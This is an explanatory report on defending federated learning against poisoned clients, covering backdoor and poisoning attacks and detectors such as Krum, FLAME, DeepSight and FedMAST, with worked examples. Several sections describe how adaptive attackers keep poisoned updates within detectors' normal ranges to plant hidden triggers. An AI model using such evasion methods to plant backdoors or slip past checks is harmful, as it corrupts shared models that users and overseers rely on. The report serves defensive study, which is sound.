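# Detecting poisoned clients in federated learning from their model updates: signals, access and differing client architectures

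## Federated training and the poisoned client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many holders, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how the model behaves. The server combines the changes and sends out the updated model for another round. This keeps the data private, but the server cannot directly check how a client produced its changes. A client under hostile control can send changes that damage the shared model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Because the server cannot see the data, many defences examine the changes instead and try to identify the clients whose changes seem wrong.

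### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard procedure, FederatedAveraging, or FedAvg. They worked at Google and designed the procedure with phones in mind. For example, a keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, which includes private information such as passwords.

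At the start of a round the server draws a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters, w. Client k trains from that point on its own examples, usually making several passes over them, and ends with parameters wₖ. The difference is its local update:

Δₖ = wₖ − w

The server takes a weighted average of the local updates and adds it to the old parameters:

w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

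Here nₖ is the number of examples that client k trained on, and n is the total over the clients that report in this round. The new parameters w′ open the next round. In the original version the clients return wₖ itself, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. (The original pseudo-code also writes the sum over all clients, although only the chosen ones report.)

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg therefore relies on clients sharing the starting point w, which also makes their updates comparable.

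As for clients that send corrupted updates, McMahan and colleagues named the problem and left it outside the scope of their work.

### What a single report can do to an average

Suppose the model has one parameter, now at 2.0, and ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine honest clients report updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9.0. If the tenth client reports 1.0, the average is 1.0 and the parameter moves to 3.0. If the tenth client reports −509, the sum is −500, the average is −50 and the parameter moves to −48. The tenth client can force any average u by reporting 10u − 9.0.

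*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in general, one participant can make the server's weighted sum equal any vector, whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server uses. The participant subtracts everyone else's weighted contributions from the target, divides by its own weight and reports the result. The proof assumes that the hostile participant knows all the other reports. If it has to guess them, it will miss the target, but in the ten-client case only by a tenth of its error in estimating their sum.

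This attack depends on the server accepting updates of any size. If the server limited every update to between −2 and 2, the tenth client could lower the average from 1.0 to no less than 0.7 in one round, though it could repeat the attack in later rounds.

FedAvg's weights give an attacker a second way to move the average, because the server relies on each client to report its own example count, nₖ. Suppose the nine honest clients hold 100 examples each and the tenth claims 9,100. The tenth then has 91% of the weight, and an unremarkable update of −1.0 pulls the average to −0.82. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every reporting client the same weight.

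### Kinds of poisoning

A client is poisoned if its owner or an intruder has manipulated its data, its training or what it reports to the server. These cases differ enough that a detector that works against one may be useless against another.

An attacker may manipulate only the client's training data. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who relabels every picture of an apple as a banana. The client then follows the training procedure correctly, and its update is the true result of training on false examples. This is data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training procedure or the reported update, so the numbers the server receives need not come from any normal training run. The −509 above is a crude example of model poisoning.

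*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed how much more an attacker can do by controlling a client's whole training process rather than only its data. Such an attacker controls the data and training settings, can alter the finished parameters before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 such clients were enough to make the model produce the attacker's chosen word half the time. An attacker who poisoned only the data needed 400. In some experiments, a single client chosen in a single round planted a behaviour that the joint model then showed every time. These results are now eight years old and concern averaging without protection, but they set the problem that most later detectors are designed to solve.

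Attackers also have different goals. Some want to make the model worse at everything, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls availability poisoning. NIST notes that in federated learning this usually takes a large percentage of the clients. That seems to contradict Blanchard and colleagues, who showed that one client is enough. Their result probably differs because it applies to a server that simply averages the updates, while the later attacks had to get past servers that limit the size of updates.

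Other attackers want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a small patch of pixels added to an image. It can also be a feature that occurs naturally, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input to activate the backdoor. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers to label cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds.

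*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows for both fake clients that an attacker adds to the system and genuine clients that an attacker has taken over. The owner of a phone with malware on it may not know that it sends poisoned updates. Strange updates can also occur without an attacker. Blanchard and colleagues use the word Byzantine for any participant that behaves arbitrarily, and the practical causes they mention are stalled processes and biases in how the data samples are distributed. A device affected in these ways is not a poisoned client, although its update may look like one from a poisoned client. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a borderline case, the free-rider, which sends random or near-random updates to avoid the work of training. An inspector can rarely distinguish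 these cases from the updates alone, but they need different responses, such as expelling a malicious owner or cleaning or repairing a phone.

It is unclear how often clients are poisoned outside the laboratory. The real poisoning incidents NIST lists affected Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and none involved federated learning. Almost everything known about poisoned clients comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned the clients themselves.

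### Why ordinary accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

The natural way to check a trained model is to run it on test inputs with known answers, and this works for general damage. NIST observes that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures because it causes a large drop, though it would be better to detect it before training ends.

A backdoor, by contrast, is designed to keep the model good at its main task. An ordinary test set contains few or no inputs with the trigger. If 5 test images in 10,000 happened to carry it and the model got all five wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points, well within the noise of training.

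*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* reports 2025 experiments on plain averaging under attack, with the same mix of data at every client. A model for recognising handwritten digits classified 97.6% of ordinary inputs correctly, while the backdoor worked on 78.2% of triggered ones. On the CIFAR photographs, a harder task, accuracy was 69.2% and the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time. Someone who saw only the two accuracy figures would attribute the gap to the difficulty of the tasks and have no reason to suspect either model.

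The server needs the trigger to test for the backdoor directly, and the attacker has no reason to share it. The server may also lack inputs to test on. Dao and colleagues assume that it holds no clean data, since collecting such data would undercut the purpose of federated learning.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of honest clients it flags, and its miss rate is the share of poisoned clients it misses. Many papers report the true positive rate instead, which is one minus the miss rate. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the final model does what the attacker wants. All three can be measured only in experiments, where the researcher knows which clients are poisoned and what the trigger is.

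A detector can miss most poisoned clients while also flagging most honest ones. *FedSurrogate* (2026) tests an earlier detector, FedGrad, against a backdoor attack designed for stealth. FedGrad caught 1.0% of the poisoned clients and flagged between 98% and 100% of the honest ones.

When poisoned clients are rare, most of the clients a detector flags can be honest, even if its error rates are modest. Suppose there are 1,000 honest clients and 10 poisoned ones, and the detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. It flags 50 honest clients and 9 poisoned ones, so about six in seven flagged clients are honest.

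An average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between honest clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tests a detector called FedMAST and counts a rejection each time the detector throws out an honest client's update in a round. Under one attack, with data unevenly spread over the clients, FedMAST rejected five honest clients that took part repeatedly 82.98% of the time, and the other honest clients 19.00% of the time. Together these imply an overall false alarm rate of about 24%. The model's accuracy hardly changed, from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% in the last round, so ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a detector is repeatedly excluding the same few honest clients.

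A low attack success rate does not prove that the detector found the attackers. Dou and colleagues separate defences that identify and remove poisoned clients from defences that only limit the harm such clients can do. The median belongs to the second group. If the server in the ten-client example takes the middle value of the ten updates instead of their mean, it gets 1.0, and the report of −509 has no effect. But the median does not identify the tenth client, so its miss rate as a detector is 100%, and the client remains in training for the next round.

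The same gap can appear with a real detector. *FedSurrogate* inspects only the few layers that carry the backdoor signal. Occasionally it misses a poisoned update, but the backdoor still does not take hold. *FedSurrogate* attributes this to the missed updates being too weak to build up, especially when later rounds catch the same client. According to NIST, most backdoors of this kind also fade once the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, so a low attack success rate long after the attack may have nothing to do with detection.

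*Defending the Edge* (2025) warns, however, that rare errors by an otherwise accurate detector let a backdoor accumulate over many rounds. Whether missed updates are harmless or build up into a backdoor depends on how much each one contributes and how often they occur. Telling which is happening requires looking at the miss rate and the attack success rate together.

### What detection takes for granted

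In this report, the inspector is whoever runs the detector. It may be the server, another client, or a sealed program that neither of them can look into. An inspector can find poisoned clients from their updates only if three conditions hold, and each is open to question.

Poisoning is easy to see in an update when one value is −509 and the others are close to 1. A backdoor is a much smaller change that affects how the model treats a few inputs and is spread over millions of parameters. As early as 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker could make poisoned updates pass the anomaly detectors they tried.

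Dao and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that sees every client's update in the clear. Many systems hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal the data behind it. Under secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates but not the individual updates, the server in the example would receive only −500. That sum would show that something had gone badly wrong, but not which of the ten clients was responsible. If the tenth client had reported −2, the sum would have been 7, and the server would probably not have detected anything.

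This comparison exposes a poisoned client only if the honest clients send similar updates. In the example, the nine honest updates were chosen to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Real clients hold different data, and if their honest updates ran from −3 to 4, a poisoned update of −2 would fall within that range. The comparison also assumes that all ten clients are reporting on the same parameter. If clients train networks with different architectures, a number in one client's update may have no counterpart in another's.

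## Signs of poisoning in the numbers of an update

An inspector that sees the separate updates of a single round can compare them without knowing anything about the clients' data. For this purpose an update is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each parameter of the model. Its length, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the distance between two updates is the length of their difference. The cosine compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

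cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Length and direction

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *FLAME* that an inspector needs to measure both direction and length because attacks affect them differently. A client that trains for a long time on many triggered examples produces a model that points in an unusual direction. A client that multiplies its update to outweigh the others keeps a normal direction but makes the update far too long. An attacker can also keep both deviations small, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that no inspector can be sure of finding every such model.

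Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients report the updates below. Client E is poisoned.

| Client | Update | Length | Length score | Cosine with the mean update | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5.00 | 1.6 | 0.987 | 0.2 |
| B | (5, 3) | 5.83 | 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.7 |
| C | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 0.0 | 0.954 | 1.1 |
| D | (5, 4) | 6.40 | 1.9 | 0.981 | 0.0 |
| E | (5, −2) | 5.39 | 0.7 | 0.651 | 13.1 |

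The scores show how unusual each value is for this round:

score = |value − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the five distances from the median. The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on roughly the same scale as a standard deviation. For the lengths, the median is 5.66 and the distances from it are 0.66, 0.17, 0, 0.75 and 0.27, so the MAD is 0.27. E's length is ordinary, but the cosine between E's update and the mean update (4.6, 2.4) has a score of 13.1, far above the usual cut-off of 3.

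The ordinary mean and standard deviation would not have worked here, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Among five values, none can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of 3 would never flag a client.

If E had instead reported (50, 30), ten times B's update, the result would be reversed. Its direction would match B's exactly, and its length of 58.3 would score about 62. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) uses the same two measures of abnormality but compares each client with its own previous update.

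### Layers and singular values

A measurement taken over the whole network can miss a change in a small part of it. Suppose an update has length 10 and the part belonging to one layer has length 1. If an attacker doubles that part, the total length rises only to 10.15. Many detectors therefore measure layers separately or calculate each layer's share of the total. The final layer gets special attention because it turns the features the network has recognised into labels, and a backdoor has to connect a trigger with a label.

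Singular values describe the shape of a change within a layer. A layer's parameters form a matrix, or table of numbers, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are those strengths in descending order. Dividing each by their total gives its share, pⱼ. An inspector can summarize the shares by the largest, p₁, and by the spectral entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is high when the shares are nearly equal. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a top share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09.

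*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) combines an entropy measure with the share held by the strongest few values, because they respond to opposite disturbances. Entropy rises when poisoning is scattered over many patterns, which evens out the shares, while the share of the strongest values rises when poisoning is concentrated in an update's main patterns.

### Closeness as a sign of honesty

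Krum, the detector that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses only the distances between updates. The server first sets f, the number of hostile participants to tolerate among n. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. It then applies the update with the lowest sum and discards the rest. The sum leaves out the farthest updates because a few very remote ones could otherwise distort every score.

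In the example above, with n = 5 and f = 1, each update's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. A, B, C and D all score 1 + 1 = 2, while E scores 25 + 26 = 51. Krum breaks the tie in favour of the lowest identifier, so the model uses only A's update, (4, 3), and the updates from three honest clients are discarded. The MultiKrum variant averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum keeps training moving in roughly the right direction if 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n participants are hostile, and if the honest updates agree closely enough. The second condition is demanding. With ten participants, one of them hostile, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. The true gradient is the direction in which the model's error changes fastest, computed over all the data.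 The proof also assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same source, but phones and hospitals do not.

Krum has nevertheless worked well in some recent tests. Dao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a fixed trigger over 300 rounds. Near the end of the attack, the trigger worked 58.2% of the time under plain averaging and 5.1% under Krum. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 94.9% to 6.4%, while defences that treat each parameter separately only lowered the rate to 49.8%. But Krum's results varied widely between repeated runs when the attacker wanted general damage instead of a backdoor.

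Krum fails when poisoned updates lie closer to one another than honest ones do. Dao and colleagues found this when poisoned clients sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. The backdoor worked 75.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 under Krum, compared with 0.8% under an average that drops the extreme values of each parameter.

Dao and colleagues tested MultiKrum as a detector by giving it the number of poisoned updates in each round, which no real server has, and having it reject that many. Under the fixed-trigger attack, it caught 83.0% of the poisoned updates and had the best balance of catches and false alarms among the six detectors they compared.

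### Grouping by direction

FLAME, the system Nguyen and colleagues built, does not need to know the number of attackers. It has four steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distance, 1 − cos, between every pair of submitted models.
2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups models that lie close together. A group must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one. The server rejects every model outside it.
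3. The server shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length S, multiplying it by S/‖Δ‖.
4. It averages what is left and adds a little random noise, in proportion to S, to blur any backdoor that survived.

On the five updates above, FLAME would group A to D and reject E, then shorten B and D to a length of 5.66. Only the grouping and rejection are detection. Nguyen and colleagues aim them at models that deviate widely in direction, which can do the most harm, and rely on shortening and noise for the others.

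Later tests of FLAME gave very different results. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FLAME caught 11.5% of the poisoned updates under the fixed-trigger attack, and only 4.1% of the updates it flagged were poisoned. Every round they counted had at least one poisoned client among ten, so flagging clients at random would have been right at least 10% of the time. The backdoor worked on 84.2% of triggered inputs, more often than under plain averaging, probably because FLAME threw out honest clients and so gave the poisoned ones a larger share of the average.

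*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for networks in which clients exchange models directly without a server, ranks FLAME among the two most consistent defences. With FLAME in place, backdoors still had an average success rate of 34.1% across all attacks, datasets and divisions of the data. The two benchmarks differ in so many respects that neither this figure nor the worse one from the other benchmark can be used to predict how FLAME would perform elsewhere.

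Both benchmarks include attacks that optimise the trigger itself, and the results for these attacks are hard to interpret. Dao and colleagues write that under one of them detection fell to near-random levels for every method, but in their figures MultiKrum still caught 81.8% of the poisoned updates. The backdoor still worked every time. They also found that such triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model on up to 60% of test images before any client had sent a poisoned update. Part of the attacks' success therefore comes from a weakness already in the honest model, which inspecting updates cannot remove.

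AlignIns, a detector from 2025, examines direction in more detail using two checks, which are described in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The first computes the cosine between an update and the current global model. The second takes the largest entries of each update and counts how many have the same sign as most clients' entries for that parameter. In the example, E's second entry has the opposite sign from the majority's. AlignIns rejects updates with unusual values on a median-based score and limits the length of the rest.

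### Closeness as a sign of collusion

Krum and FLAME both treat similarity between updates as evidence of honesty. Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, treat it as evidence of poisoning. They argue that honest clients' updates scatter because they train on varied data, whereas poisoned clients send similar updates because they pursue the same goal.

Their detector takes only the final layer's part of each update and reduces it to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the updates differ most. K-means, a standard clustering method, divides the resulting points into two groups. The detector computes the average cosine between the members of each group and suspects the group with the higher value, even if it is the larger one. A separate check compares each client with its own past updates. (The description of STAR-FL has the server remove clients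 that fail both checks, but its pseudo-code keeps only those that pass both, which is much stricter.)

The rule needs at least two poisoned clients in a round. Among the five updates above, K-means would put E in a group of its own. That group would have no pair to compare, so only the honest group would have an average cosine. In the smallest attack in Tabassum and Wu's experiments, 2 of 20 clients were poisoned and the server drew half of the clients each round, so about three rounds in four had fewer than the two poisoned clients the rule needs.

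With 30% of clients poisoned, STAR-FL cut the attack success rate from 77.5% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 3.6% on clothing images. It is unclear how much of this is due to detection, because STAR-FL also reverses the server's step for any parameter on which the remaining clients do not clearly agree on the sign. With 10% of clients poisoned, this measure alone held attack success to 1.3% on the clothing images and 4.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.3% and 3.2% for the full system. Tabassum and Wu report neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate, so their results show that the whole system weakens backdoors, but not that it identifies poisoned clients.

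In another test, the attacker changed tactics to avoid detection, and attack success stayed below 5%. However, this attacker did not tune its updates against the detector's actual scores.

### Many measurements and a vote

Each detector so far depends on one or two signals. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* introduced FedMAST in September 2026, which computes and combines 22 structural features of each update. The features fall into five families.

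| Family | Features |
|---|---|
| Size and distance | Length of the update; distance from the round's mean update; distance from the historical baseline; cosine with the round's mean |
| Alignment | Cosine with the mean of the other clients; cosine with the baseline; similarity of the lengths in the network's six stages to the round's average; share of final-layer entries whose sign matches the baseline |
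| Division between layers | Length in the final layer; length in layer 4; the final layer's share of the total; ratio of the final layer to the earlier stages; the final layer's share combined with the highest kurtosis in the earlier stages |
| Shape | Spectral entropy of the final layer; share of its largest singular value; skewness of layer 4; kurtosis of layer 3; highest kurtosis in the earlier stages |
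| Agreement across layers | Layer 4's cosine with the round's mean; the final layer's cosine with the mean of the other clients; evenness of the change over the output classes; largest entry of layer 4 relative to its length |

Skewness measures how lopsided a set of numbers is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from a few extreme values. The baseline summarises updates that the server accepted earlier. Several features describe a particular layer, so every client must train a network that has that layer.

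FedMAST converts each feature to a median-based score as in the worked example and then calculates three overall scores for the client:

- **Round score.** Within each family, FedMAST averages the two most extreme feature scores. The round score is the highest of the five averages.
- **Pair score.** FedMAST combines two related features a and b as √(zₐ² + z_b²), where z is a feature's score. It does this for four fixed pairs and keeps the highest result. One pair, for example, joins the distance from the baseline with the length in layer 4, in case an attacker keeps the whole update near normal but concentrates the change in a late layer. Two features that each score 2.5 give a pair score of 3.5.
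- **History score.** FedMAST repeats the round calculation, but measures how far the client's feature scores lie from those of previously accepted updates.

Each overall score has a threshold, set from the median and MAD of that score across the round's clients. A client that exceeds at least two of the three thresholds gets a hard flag, which normally leads to rejection.

Six more features are not part of this vote: the share of the largest singular value and the spectral entropy in each of layers 2, 3 and 4. FedMAST combines them into one number, which is positive when the singular values are more evenly spread than usual. It keeps the number's sign and maintains a running average for each client, weighting the old average 70% and the new value 30%. A small deviation therefore counts if it persists in one direction. A client that scores 0.8 every time stays at 0.8, above the minimum of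 0.5 for a flag, while one that alternates between 0.8 and −0.8 is down to 0.30 by its fifth appearance.

After a client has appeared five times, FedMAST can flag it on this spectral score alone. The threshold is the 85th percentile of scores among clients with enough appearances, or 0.5 if that is higher. FedMAST can therefore flag up to about 15% of those clients even when none are poisoned.

After the vote, FedMAST checks whether the updates it accepted are farther from the historical record than those it rejected, and chooses again if they are. If too few clients remain, two additional scores, one for a client's trend and one for its past rankings, affect which clients the server readmits. In any round that looks suspicious, the server takes the median of each parameter over the accepted updates instead of the mean.

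The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, with ten drawn in each of 200 rounds. Against six published attacks, FedMAST accepted between 0% and 7.7% of the poisoned updates and rejected between 4.2% and 23.8% of the honest ones. The attack success rate averaged 1.51%, partly because of containment. Under LGA, a 2025 attack that imitates the direction of honest updates, the server used the median in 98% of the rounds with poisoned clients.

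The conditions also favoured the detector. FedMAST began with a record of 50 attack-free rounds, which a server may not have. Without this record, and under attack from the first round, it accepted the poisoned updates of the first two rounds, and the backdoor worked about 20% of the time. It then rejected all 98 poisoned updates that followed. The network had only about 270,000 parameters. The ± figures describe variation between rounds of a run, so they do not show how much the outcome would change if the experiment were repeated.

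### An attacker who knows the detector

With any of these methods, an attacker who knows which signals the inspector computes can keep them within the normal range. Fenaux and colleagues state this more generally using the deviation δ of an attack, which is the distance between the average poisoned update and the average honest one. Any outlier detector that lets some updates through must also let through poisoned ones with a small enough δ. They tested seven defences, including Krum and FLAME, against an attacker who knew the method, its settings and every honest update of the round. All seven failed, three of them with a single poisoned client out of 20. Fenaux and colleagues also designed an attack on AlignIns but did not run it.

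*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* replies that a backdoor has to change the model somewhere. If the attacker suppresses one signal and still wants the backdoor to work, the change will show up in another. To test this, the three researchers who designed FedMAST also designed an attack against it, CovertLayers, which keeps the size, direction and layer profile of its updates close to normal. These are the attack success rates they report for the 200-round run:

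| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100.00% |
| MultiKrum | 99.67% |
| AlignIns | 99.53% |
| FLAME | 32.84% |
| FedMAST | 1.53% |

In the listed settings, the attack starts in round 30, so the 100% can hardly be an average over all 200 rounds. The averages for the last 100 rounds are similar: nearly 100% for plain averaging, MultiKrum and AlignIns, 26.23% for FLAME and 0.95% for FedMAST. FedMAST rejected every poisoned update in this run, along with 14.65% of the honest ones.

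This is a strong result against the attack that the researchers built, but it gives the reply less support than it seems to. The paper also reports how many poisoned updates exceeded each threshold before any vote:

| Attack | Round score | Pair score | History score | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Layers, which CovertLayers extends | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 28.0% |
| CovertLayers | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 51.5% |
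| LGA | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 89.0% |
| 3DFed | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

If CovertLayers had suppressed some signals and disturbed others in doing so, at least one of the first three columns should have dropped clearly. The only change in those columns was a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the pair score, so the disguise failed. The rise in the spectral column from 28.0% to 51.5% may be a side effect of the disguise, and it is the only sign in this comparison that other signals were disturbed.

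LGA provides better evidence because it barely registered on the three voting scores but still left a persistent spectral trace. It also shows how much detection can depend on one signal. Without the spectral score, FedMAST rejected 29.63% of LGA's poisoned updates and 24.97% of the honest ones, so it could barely distinguish them. The researchers designed the spectral score with attacks of this type in mind, and no attacker has yet had the chance to adapt to it.

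The first three columns also rise and fall together, as expected of scores that FedMAST calculates from the same 22 features. A two-of-three vote therefore offers less protection than it would with three independent scores. The pair score is high whenever one of its two features is extreme, whatever the other does, so it does not really test whether the two fit together. It still helps a little. Without it, FedMAST's catch rate against an older attack fell from 99% to 92%.

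A backdoor works only if the poisoned update differs from the one the same client would have sent honestly. Detection also requires that difference to be larger than the normal variation between honest clients, which is not guaranteed. The evidence shows only that several signals used together have caught attacks designed to avoid some of them.

This claim has not been tested against stronger attackers. The attacker using CovertLayers did not know the honest updates, the thresholds or the stored history, and so was much weaker than the one Fenaux and colleagues used. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* defers to future work tests of an attacker who optimises directly against the spectral score, and of one who returns under new identities to erase the client's history. All the results on FedMAST come from that paper, and no independent group has yet repeated them or designed its own attack.

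Fenaux and colleagues do not expect detection alone to be enough, so they combine a detector for large deviations with a brief retraining of the global model on clean examples, which removes weakly planted backdoors. Their three best combinations withstood the fully informed attacker in every setting they tried. However, the server may not have the clean data that retraining requires, typically 1% to 4% as much as the clients have.

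## Signs found by running the submitted model or following a client over time

The measurements described so far use only the numbers in the updates. An inspector can also add an update Δ to the parameters w that the server sent out, which gives the client's complete trained model, and run that model to see how it responds to inputs. An inspector that stores updates can predict what a client should report next and compare the prediction with what arrives. Both kinds of evidence address a weakness of outlier detection, which can flag an honest client whose update is unusual only because its data are unusual.

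### Working out what a client trained on

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tries to tell poisoned data from merely unusual data by estimating which labels a client trained on. They argue that the attacker must trade the strength of the backdoor against the risk of detection. A poisoned client that trains mostly on triggered examples plants a strong backdoor, but the attacker's chosen label then dominates its training data. Using fewer triggered examples makes the client harder to recognise but weakens the backdoor, and a limit on the length of updates stops the client from compensating by scaling up its update.

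The dominance of one label is visible in the network's final layer, which has one output unit per label. Each training example changes the unit for its own label most, so frequent labels accumulate larger changes. DeepSight adds up the absolute changes in the parameters of unit i, which are a constant bᵢ and the weights wᵢₕ that connect the unit to the layer before it. It then turns the results into shares:

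Eᵢ = |Δbᵢ| + Σₕ |Δwᵢₕ|

Cᵢ = Eᵢ² / Σⱼ Eⱼ²

The shares are only a rough guide to how often each label occurred, partly because squaring exaggerates the differences. DeepSight therefore counts how many labels have a share above a cut-off. The cut-off is the client's largest share multiplied by 1% or by 1/P, whichever is greater, where P is the number of labels. With four labels, the calculation could look like this:

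| Client | E for the four labels | Shares | Cut-off | Labels above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 0.37, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.09 | 4 |
| Poisoned | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.23 | 1 |

DeepSight marks a client as suspicious if its count is below half the median count. If most clients have a count of 4, the limit is 2, and the poisoned client falls below it. Scaling up the update would not change the client's count, because the scaling factor cancels out when DeepSight converts the changes to shares.

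For its second measurement, DeepSight runs the submitted models. The server has no test data, so it uses 20,000 random inputs. The models' outputs for these inputs are meaningless, but heavy training on one label raises that label's probability whatever the input. For each label, DeepSight divides the submitted model's probability by the current global model's and averages the ratio over all inputs. If the global model gives a label a probability of 0.01 and the submitted model gives it 0.03, the ratio is 3. The server repeats the test with two more sets of random inputs.

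Clients with similar data should have similar shares and similar ratios. DeepSight groups the clients by each of these measurements and by the cosine distances between the changes in their output constants. It merges the three groupings into one and rejects a whole group if at least a third of its members are suspicious. An honest client with unusual data can therefore be accepted even if its group is small, whereas FLAME rejects everyone outside the majority group. DeepSight then shortens long updates to the median length and averages the accepted ones. In the last round of training it averages each group separately, so a client receives only its own group's model.

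Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on two tasks with 100 clients each, using small recurrent networks, which process sequences. In one task, 10 poisoned clients made a word-prediction model recommend a restaurant, and in the other, 25 made an intrusion detector accept traffic from the Mirai malware. Both backdoors worked every time under plain averaging. DeepSight rejected every poisoned client and no honest ones, and neither backdoor worked.

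On CIFAR-10, attack success also fell from 100% to 0%. The filter accepted all 20 poisoned clients among the 100, so the later steps must have stopped the backdoor. The same happened in a variant where each client held pictures with only one label, which made honest training data as concentrated as poisoned data.

In the intrusion task, DeepSight's filter missed all 25 poisoned clients when triggered examples made up 5% of a poisoned client's data, and missed 6 at 8% or 10%. It also failed when the attacker tried to hide many kinds of malware traffic at once. With 13 kinds, the backdoor worked 42.9% of the time with the filter alone and 43.9% with no defence. Adding the limit on length reduced this to 1.1%. DeepSight as a whole withstood these attacks, but its filter mainly detects strong, simple backdoors.

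### Comparing responses to real inputs

Reference data, meaning inputs the inspector holds and can run submitted models on, allow a closer comparison. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, give every submitted image classifier the same picture and compare which parts of it the classifiers rely on. Their detector, LayerCAM-AE, works as follows:

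1. The server runs the picture through a submitted model up to the last convolutional layer. This layer produces a set of grids, each showing where in the picture the network found a particular pattern.
2. For each position in each grid, the server calculates how much a slightly stronger response there would raise the score of a chosen label. It sets negative effects to zero and multiplies the others by the response. Adding up the grids gives a heat map of the regions that support the label.
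3. The server trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the heat maps of all clients. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct common maps well, so a large error suggests an unusual map.
4. A client is suspicious if its error exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. The server removes clients that are suspicious in at least two of three rounds. (The published formula, read literally, removes those that pass at least twice.)

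GradCAM-AE differs only in the heat maps. It gives each grid a single weight, which loses detail.

Zheng and colleagues used 21 honest clients and 3 poisoned clients that kept their models close in distance to the honest ones. With ResNet-50, a common image network, LayerCAM-AE made no mistakes on photographs of house numbers or on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures with 100 labels, whether or not the data were spread evenly. GradCAM-AE also caught every poisoned client, but on CIFAR-100 it flagged 1.6% of the honest clients when the data were spread evenly and 1.0% when they were not. MultiKrum, which relies on the distances the attackers had controlled, caught at most 8% of the poisoned clients.

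These attackers wanted to make the model worse at everything, so the perfect scores are not evidence that heat maps can reveal backdoors. The right threshold also depends on how many clients are poisoned. If 3 of 24 clients are poisoned and share the same high error, while the rest share the same low error, the three lie 2.65 standard deviations above the average. With 8 poisoned clients, the distance falls to 1.41, so a threshold that catches three could miss all eight.

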